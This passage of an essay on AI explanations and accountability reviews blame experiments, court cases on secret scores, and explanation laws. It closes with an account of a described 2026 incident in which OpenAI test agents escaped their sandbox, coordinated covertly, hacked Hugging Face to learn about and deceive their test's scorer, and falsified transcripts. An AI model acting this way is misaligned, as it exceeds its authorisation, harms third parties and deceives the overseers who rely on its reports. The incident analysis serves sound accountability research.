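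The ordinary explanations gave participants little reason to change their minds about people. "Taylor lacked experience" contains no information about how the developer built the system or whether the firm had checked it. The discriminatory explanation revealed a wrong that both of them could have prevented. Under the path model, this difference in content should matter more than whether an explanation is present. A better test of the views held by supporters of explainable AI would have to use explanations that contain evidence about people's conduct, such as a record showing that the developer kept an input after a warning.

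The results also give a dishonest developer a reason to hide discrimination. Participants blamed the developer less when the system gave an innocent explanation, or none, than when its explanation disclosed discrimination. Lima and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the mere presence of an explanation does not shift blame, because a developer would have to choose a misleading one deliberately. But the earlier work on fairwashing and cherry-picking shows that misleading explanations can be easy to produce.

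### Why people blame the system

People blamed the developer more when the system discriminated, but surprisingly they did not blame the system itself more. Lima and colleagues, following Bigman and colleagues, suggest that people do not think machines have the kind of mind that could hold a prejudice. They also cite research in which people felt less outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, and were more willing to endorse stereotypes after an algorithm had made an unfair decision.

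To find out what did affect blame of the system, the researchers read participants' written reasons for their ratings. Some wrote that the system had made the decision and was to blame, and these people blamed it about as much as they blamed the developer and the user. Others wrote that nobody can blame software, and gave it almost no blame. A third group pointed out that people had programmed the system. Adding these categories to a statistical model of the ratings raised the share of variation it explained from about 3% to 44%.

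The researchers conclude that how much people blame an AI system depends mainly on whether they think blaming a machine makes sense. This is plausible, but the figure of 44% overstates the evidence. Participants wrote their reasons after giving their ratings, and someone who has just given the system a zero is likely to write that software cannot be at fault. In the third study, the researchers tried to influence these beliefs by telling some participants that the system had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how much control people thought the developer had, so the experiment could not show whether changing the belief would change the blame.

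Other researchers have had more success in varying how autonomous a machine seems. NC State describes an experiment by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan in which people usually blamed a robot after being told that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it. Gillan asks whether employers will want robots that can take the blame for errors if this makes it harder to hold human employees accountable. *Hazardous machinery*, by Dawtry and Callan, reports three experiments in which people assigned more agency to machines described as autonomous robots, and in turn blamed them more.

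These findings support part of the 2022 argument by showing that the way someone describes a machine can affect how much people blame it. A letter that begins "our system has decided" might lead an applicant to blame the system more than one that begins "we have decided, using a score". But none of these experiments varied the wording of an explanation in this way.

Participants who wrote that the system was to blame gave its developer about a third of a point more blame than others did. This is evidence against the 2022 argument, which also requires that blaming the machine protects the developer. Participants in the first study also held the humans more responsible than the system for ensuring that the decision was correct. On average, they rated the developer's responsibility at 4.10 out of 6, the user's at 4.03 and the system's at 2.66. The explanations did not change these ratings.

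However, participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the system without blaming the developer any less. People who judge everyone harshly would also give high ratings to both. The positive relationship therefore does not rule out that an explanation could shift an individual's blame from one to the other.

### Blaming an app for poisoning a friend

The participants in these studies judged other people's decisions, but in *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues asked people how much they would blame themselves for following bad advice from an AI. Their participants looked at photographs of mushrooms and decided which they would pick, with help from an app that classified each one as edible or not. They then imagined relying on the app, picking a mushroom and giving it to a friend, who was poisoned.

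The researchers expected that explanations might make it harder to use the app as a scapegoat. If an explanation highlights the wrong part of a mushroom, the user can see that the app is mistaken and prevent the harm, so she should blame herself more and the app less.

In the first study, 410 people classified 15 mushrooms. About half saw only the app's answers. The others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the app and similar images from its training data. People who saw explanations blamed the AI less, giving it 3.72 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.15 in the other group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.012) but small, at a quarter of a standard deviation. People who saw explanations also blamed themselves slightly more, at 5.53 compared with 5.34, but this difference was not significant.

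The second study tested three kinds of explanation separately, with 501 people.

| Explanation | Blame of the AI | Blame of oneself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.72 | 4.61 |
| Heat map | 4.53 | 4.71 |
| Similar training images | 4.62 | 4.95 |
| Highlighted areas labelled with what the model had detected | 4.60 | 4.74 |

After correcting for multiple comparisons, Mara and colleagues found that none of the explanations had a significant effect on either kind of blame. They report this as a failure to replicate their first result.

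However, it is weak evidence against that result. With about 125 people per group, a study would detect an effect as large as the first study's only about half the time, and less often after correcting for several comparisons. All three groups given explanations blamed the AI slightly less than the group without. The confidence interval for each group includes both a reduction as large as the first study's and no effect.

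The second study also differed from the first in several ways that could have affected the results. Participants saw one kind of explanation instead of two together, and classified the mushrooms as part of a game. The imagined friend was now very interested in mushrooms, so participants might have expected him to notice the danger. They also rated how much they blamed the friend and the developers, which participants in the first study had not done.

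In both studies, nobody saw an explanation for the mushroom that poisoned the friend. Participants had only their general experience of the app to judge whether they would have spotted the mistake. Someone who really had poisoned a friend could go back to the app, see that the heat map had highlighted a patch of grass, and blame herself for ignoring it.

Neither study supports the prediction that explanations increase blame of the machine. In the second study, participants gave the AI average ratings of 1.80 for free will and 1.79 for intentions on scales from 1 to 5, yet they blamed it almost as much as they blamed themselves. Those who attributed more free will or intention to it did not blame it noticeably more. These results give little support to the 2022 argument that reasons make a system look intentional and therefore blameworthy. Mara and colleagues see an indirect connection between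 attributing a mind to the AI and blaming it, because participants who considered it responsible for its actions blamed it more and also tended to attribute more of a mind to it.

How much people blamed the AI was almost unrelated to how much they blamed themselves (the correlation was 0.01). If many of them were using the AI as a scapegoat, we would expect those who blamed it more to blame themselves less. The correlation between blame of the AI and blame of its developers was 0.63, which fits the finding about developers in the hiring and medical studies. A few participants did defend themselves by writing that the AI had told them to pick the mushroom.

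### When a robot justifies its action

Malle and Phillips tested justifications, a kind of explanation that goes beyond describing why a machine acted. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants, on robots that have to violate one norm to follow another. For instance, a care robot might have to choose between keeping a patient's secret and warning his doctor.

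A robot in this position could explain why it acted or justify the action by naming the norms and values it upheld. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored trust more than explanations did, even among people who disagreed with what the robot had done. Malle and Phillips conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular action and still respect its general competence to make decisions.

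The path model is one way to reconcile this with the experiments on hiring and medicine. In its fourth step, reasons affect blame when people think that an action was intentional. People can easily see a robot that chooses between two norms as acting intentionally. A system that misclassifies a heart attack or a mushroom seems to have made a mistake, and under the model, people respond to mistakes by considering who should have prevented them and who could have. This would explain why a bad reason increased blame of the developer but not of the system. No experiment has tested this explanation by giving the same reasons to a robot and to hiring software.

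The larger samples may explain part of the difference, because they could reveal effects that the other experiments would have missed. The experiments also measured different outcomes. Malle and Phillips measured disapproval of the robot and trust in it, so their experiments do not show that a justification would reduce blame of the company that made the robot.

If people respond to a robot's justification without knowing how it reached its decision, a company could benefit from having its system give convincing justifications, even unfaithful ones. An applicant who read that she was refused credit to protect her from debts she could not afford might disapprove less of the decision, even if it really depended on her postcode.

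### Mock jurors and the blame that an AI cannot bear

Nguyen and colleagues did not test explanations, but their mock jurors had to divide 100% of the fault, so any share assigned to the AI left less for others. This design can reveal trade-offs that separate ratings cannot. Each juror considered two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. At first, jurors could assign fault to the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, or the AI system itself.

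Of the 190 jurors whose answers showed they understood both of their cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one. Jurors blamed the AI much more often when the deployer had contributed to the harm. About 40% blamed it for leaking the manuscript, but fewer than 10% blamed it over the weight-loss plan. As in the mushroom study, jurors who attributed more of a mind to everyday AI systems were at most slightly more inclined to blame the AI.

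The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault under American law, and asked them to divide the fault again. Suppose a juror had first given 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The AI's share could go entirely to the deployer, on the view that a company should answer for its product as it would for an employee. Or the juror could keep the other shares in proportion, by calculating

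new share = old share × 100 / (100 − the AI's share)

Three jurors did start with exactly these figures. One followed the first method and another the second, after rounding. The third departed from both.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Deployer takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Shares kept in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
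| Third juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI to someone other than the deployer. Jurors had assigned fault to the AI in 97 of the case judgments. Measured against the first method, fault leaked in 71 of them (73%). It moved to the victim in 23, to the user in 31 and to both in 17. Measured against the second method, which could be applied to 95 judgments, fault leaked in 26 (27%).

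The higher figure assumes that the deployer must take the AI's whole share, a moral and legal position that many jurors may not have shared. Without that assumption, keeping the other shares in proportion is not a departure. The lower figure is better evidence that removing the AI changed jurors' views of the people involved. However, it may include jurors who would have changed their answers anyway, because no group answered again with the AI still available.

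Assigning more blame to a victim can reduce her compensation. Most comparative negligence rules deduct her share of the fault from the damages. If her loss is 100,000 dollars, the third juror's change from 10% to 25% would reduce her compensation from 90,000 to 75,000 dollars. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, she would receive nothing if she had any share of the fault.

In a final stage, the jurors learned how such rules would turn their percentages into payments, and could revise their answers. Few moved a party's share across a threshold that would change who had to pay. Those who did gave a new argument or assumption about the facts as their reason, and did not mention the rule or the money. They may have sincerely reconsidered the case, but people's explanations of their own verdicts can leave out what influenced them, as a model's explanations can.

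Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow exception to the ordinary rules that would let a victim recover her whole compensation from any party that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. A deployer with 30% of the fault might then have to pay all of the third juror's 75,000 dollars. This would protect the victim when fault shifts to a user who has no money, but it would not restore the 15,000 dollars she lost when fault shifted to her.

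The experiment suggests a risk in explanations that emphasise what the machine did. If such explanations lead jurors to blame the machine, and the law then removes the machine from the case, some of that blame may not pass to its developer. To test this, researchers would have to combine the two kinds of experiment by giving jurors different explanations before they divide the fault.

### Who deserves the blame

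These experiments measure whom people blame, and people can blame the wrong party. Some philosophers hold that nobody can properly blame a machine, because it lacks the moral understanding to comprehend what it means to harm someone. Others regard blame as a social practice that people can extend to machines if doing so serves a purpose. The finding that 36% of mock jurors blamed the AI does not settle this dispute.

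Public opinion can still matter to policy. Lima and colleagues warn that liability rules that depart too far from people's judgments may produce a law that exists only in books and is unfamiliar to the people it governs. But if jurors tend to give victims undeserved blame, that is a reason for the law to correct the tendency. It is not clear from the mock-jury study whether they do. In the fake kidnapping, for example, one victim had posted the videos used to clone the voice and another had not checked the caller's story, so a juror could reasonably assign them some fault.

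Courts and regulators may still need explanations, even though explanations have only a small effect on blame. In the hiring study, participants knew that Taylor had been rejected for her gender because the researchers told them. A court would need evidence, which an explanation of the system might help to provide. Lima and colleagues accept that explanations may be necessary for holding people legally responsible, even if they do not change how the public reacts.

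The experiments also do little to test Baum and colleagues' claim that an explanation can make a hiring manager a proper target of blame. Researchers could test whether people agree by describing two managers who follow the same biased recommendation, only one of whom has seen an explanation that reveals the bias. The mushroom studies come closest, because their participants made the final decision with or without explanations. Explanations hardly increased self-blame, and people who thought they could have recognised the mistake blamed themselves only slightly more (a correlation of 0.17). But those participants had seen no explanation that pointed to the mistake.

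Short written stories have other limits as evidence. Participants in the hiring and medical studies decided for themselves what "blame" meant, and may have meant different things when blaming a developer and when blaming software. Their ratings had no consequences for anyone. The mock jurors did not deliberate together, as a real jury would. The hiring and medical stories gave no reason to doubt the explanation, whereas a developer accused of discrimination would probably dispute it.

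## Court cases and incident investigations that relied on explanations

A company may refuse to explain a decision, or give an explanation that does not fit what its system did. An Austrian woman, whom the courts call CK, faced both problems. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. Her attempt to find out why led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), on how much a person can ask to know about such a decision.

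### A credit score in Vienna

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. When CK complained, the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her this information. The company went to court, claiming that it did not have to tell her more than it already had because of a trade secret. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had been weighted equally in calculating it. In October 2019 a federal court found that this was not enough, and its decision became final.

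The company provided nothing more. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the decision but refused CK's request to do so because it thought the company had already met its obligation. She then challenged the city before Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. The expert said it had to provide at least her own data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

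The score the company had disclosed showed very good credit, yet the operator had refused her, saying she could not be relied on to pay 10 euros a month. The Vienna court saw this mismatch as one of several clear signs that the information was false, and asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that CK can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. This amounts to a right to a faithful explanation, since describing a different calculation would not satisfy it. If the company's real assessment differed from the one it had described to her, it must explain the difference. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively use their GDPR right to contest automated decisions unless they understand those decisions.

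The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, and that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. It suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how much different personal data would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation might therefore be enough for the refused loan applicant, although the lender could still choose the counterfactual that suits it.

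Someone with access to the model could test whether the lender had left out the postcode, and the Court's ruling on trade secrets makes such access possible. A company that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this. CK may therefore receive only a short explanation, but an official can compare it with the formula. This comparison requires expertise, and the Vienna court had needed an expert just to decide what to ask for.

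In an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. Otherwise the operator could say it had only followed a score, and the rating company could say it hadn't refused anyone.

The 2025 judgment requires Dun & Bradstreet to give CK an explanation, but it came more than five years after the Austrian decision in her favour. The expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of data that might have gone into the score, but the judgment concerned only the explanation, so the Court did not have to decide whether using any of them was acceptable. If the explanation shows that the company did use CK's sex or address, she will have to challenge that use separately.

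### Two American cases on secret scores

*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, the reoffending score that Rudin compares with three short rules. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors linked the car to a shooting, but he denied taking part. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because its developer kept secret how it weighted the factors. He also objected that the score took gender into account.

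The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could see his scores and check the answers behind them, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. For future cases, it ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether or how long to imprison someone, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must warn judges that the developer does not disclose the weights and that studies have questioned whether such scores overstate the risk posed by minority offenders.

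The court accepted a judge's justification of the sentence in place of an explanation of the score. Babic and colleagues defend a similar approach, but it works poorly if the score has influenced the judge. He may sincerely give reasons for a six-year sentence when he would have chosen four years had the score been low. A general warning also does not help him tell whether this score is wrong. Loomis could have found a typing error in his answers, but he could not have found a badly chosen weight because he never learned how COMPAS had weighed the factors. The developer did not have to defend the weights.

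Public school teachers in Houston had more success with a similar complaint. Their district used a statistical system called EVAAS to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and the district could dismiss teachers for low scores. The company that ran the system treated its code and formulas as trade secrets. Teachers received their scores and some general information about the method, but even their expert could not reproduce a score from what the company disclosed.

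In 2017 a federal judge refused to dismiss their claim that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He thought data-entry mistakes or faults in the code could make a score wrong, and that a teacher at risk of being fired had no way to find out. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one score on its own. Each score depended on the results of other teachers' pupils, so a correction would require the district to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might change everybody's score.

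The judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, including the claim that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions. The teachers therefore needed to show only that they could not check the system, not that it was bad. The judge did not order the company to reveal its formulas. He reasoned that if secret formulas made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to stop using them for dismissals. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

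The cases differ partly in how the scores were used. In Wisconsin a judge considered the score along with other evidence, while in Houston a low score could be the reason for a dismissal. The Houston ruling is also weaker as a precedent, because it came from a trial court and the parties settled before a trial. Unlike *Loomis*, though, it could help decision subjects by requiring a lender that cannot or will not let applicants verify a score to either open the score to inspection or stop using it. This would apply directly only to public bodies, since the constitutional guarantee does not bind private lenders.

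### Laws that require reasons

Private lenders in the United States have a separate duty to explain under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually used and include every factor that was a principal reason.

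The commentary also describes acceptable ways to choose the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. The table shows this method applied to the loan applicant's scorecard, with invented averages.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 28 | +2 |
| Years in the job | 15 | 16 | −1 |
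| Postcode | −20 | −3 | −17 |

The postcode is clearly the principal reason, and the lender has to say so. Unlike the counterfactual the Court of Justice suggested, this method leaves the lender little room to choose a more innocent reason. However, the calculation requires a model that gives points for each factor. A lender that uses a neural network has to estimate each factor's share with a post-hoc method, and different methods can produce different principal reasons.

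The commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If she believes the postcode stands in for ethnicity, she has to bring a discrimination claim, and the letter at least gives her a starting point. She can also sue a lender that gives no reasons or false ones.

In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act creates a further right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must significantly affect someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right can apply even if a loan officer makes the final choice. It applies only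 where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

The Act originally made this right available from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, but it applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so applicants may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

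A right to reasons does not determine who pays if the reasons are bad. Colorado addressed this in the 2026 law that replaced its AI Act. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the law covers state antidiscrimination claims in which an automated system materially influenced an important decision about someone. It divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

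In the loan case, the division of fault could depend on whether the developer had warned the lender about postcodes. An explanation of the model would not show this, so the court would need emails, contracts and test reports. Even with good records, the result might be hard to predict, since mock jurors varied widely in how they divided fault for the same events.

### What the Hugging Face investigators inferred about motives

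Investigators of a July 2026 incident had far more to read than CK, Loomis or the Houston teachers did. During internal tests of hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and later invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour.

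METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. Two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, and answers from nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

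The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a program through one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received an impossible task without knowing it. METR used a language model to analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and list every purpose each agent expressed.

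| Purpose expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about, or gain access to, the program that scored the test | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore for anything useful | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The analysis classed around 60% of the agents as mainly trying to learn about the scorer and roughly 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or records, though METR thinks these two purposes were often hard to separate. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions in its technical report, stating that agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material relevant to their tasks. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent that is mainly trying to learn how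 to deceive the scorer.

The chains of thought also showed that the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without using the specified weakness, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for it. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers. An investigator who saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to explain why they kept attacking other systems when they already had what they needed.

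METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised their work as unintended, although Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the models may not have considered it cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. But such concerns rarely changed what agents did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried to. Clearer instructions alone are therefore unlikely to have prevented the attack, and investigators have more reason to examine how OpenAI trained and supervised the models.

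### How far the investigators trusted the evidence

METR presents its answers as preliminary. It did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail, and the finding that agents knew they were exceeding their task came from scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts. Agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

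GPT-5.6 Sol, the language model that did most of the reading, was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had given a harmful submission an innocent-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second copy of the model review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

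Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced a model, as the planted-cue tests show. The best check would have been to rerun the agents with one fact changed, such as telling them that nobody would read their transcripts. If they had then left Hugging Face alone, that would have been evidence that the stated motive caused their behavior. But about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, so METR could not query it. Deactivating the model was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing what caused most of the agents' behavior.

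The agents' conduct provides some independent support for the purposes they expressed. Well before the attack, many of them had been working on ways to deceive the scorer, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test to obtain information about it for others. The evidence for a general interest in the scorer is therefore fairly strong, but the exact percentages for each motive are less certain.

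### Human decisions and who has answered for them

OpenAI's report records several occasions before the attack of 11–13 July on which its staff saw signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw or decided |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced unusual activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a message board. On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. |
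| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service. They took it offline and added restrictions. |
| 7 July | Staff resumed the cybersecurity tests. |

OpenAI adds that, in early July, the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* more bluntly calls the May episode a failure by OpenAI teams to raise the alarm.

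Even earlier, OpenAI had decided to run the tests without the safeguards of its public products, to measure the models' full capabilities. It had also trained the internal model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents, according to passages CyberScoop quotes from the report. One researcher told METR that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took assignments from one another. METR had agreed not to investigate this.

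These facts make a responsibility gap less likely under Matthias's conditions. After 27 June, people at OpenAI knew that agents in this test were communicating and misusing an internal service, and they could have stopped the run. They may still not have foreseen an attack on another company. To judge whether they should have, a forum would need to know what the on-call staff had read and why they thought it was safe to continue. OpenAI's entry for that day gives the advice but not the reasons for it.

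METR could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or the training that had produced the behaviour, because its agreement with the company excluded them. Outsiders therefore examined the agents' reasons, but the account of the employees' decisions came from OpenAI, their employer. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR states that the report discloses any important removals. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. METR acknowledges that it made some drafting choices partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

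According to The Decoder, METR has proposed fuller investigations, which would include tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and asking whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that these could take weeks or months.

OpenAI has answered publicly as an organisation, through its July disclosure, a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, the technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It has promised to restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects and monitor models' reasoning more closely. Hugging Face published its own account, which outsiders could compare with OpenAI's. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

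OpenAI chose the form and most of the content of these answers. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the company over the breach. Unlike METR, Hawley does not need the company's agreement on which questions to ask, so his inquiry could examine the decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

### Explanations, records and the power to act

In these cases, more explanation did not mean more accountability. The Houston teachers never learned how their scores were calculated, yet the district had to change its policy because a court could stop the dismissals. CK won a final decision that the company owed her an explanation, but for years she got nothing from the decision because the city would not enforce it. The Hugging Face investigators produced by far the most detailed explanation but had no power to impose anything on OpenAI.

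Explanations were most useful when somebody could compare them with another record. CK's case depended on a mismatch between the score she was told and the refusal she received, which she could see without technical knowledge. METR could compare what agents wrote privately with what they told one another and what they then did. Loomis had only his score and his answers, so he could not show that the score was wrong even if it was. A lender that has to give reasons for refusing an application should therefore also have to keep the application, the version of the model that scored it and the lender's own test results, so that a court can check the reasons later.

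Access matters for the same purpose, but the person affected does not need full access. The Court of Justice lets an authority examine a secret formula on CK's behalf, and METR read transcripts that the public will never see. This arrangement protects legitimate secrets, but the company must not choose which questions the examiner asks, and the examiner must publish enough for others to judge the conclusions.

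These four disputes cannot show how often an explanation leads to accountability. They became public because something had gone badly wrong or because somebody was willing to spend years in court. If a lender corrects a mistake after an applicant reads its letter and complains, there is no judgment or incident report to study.
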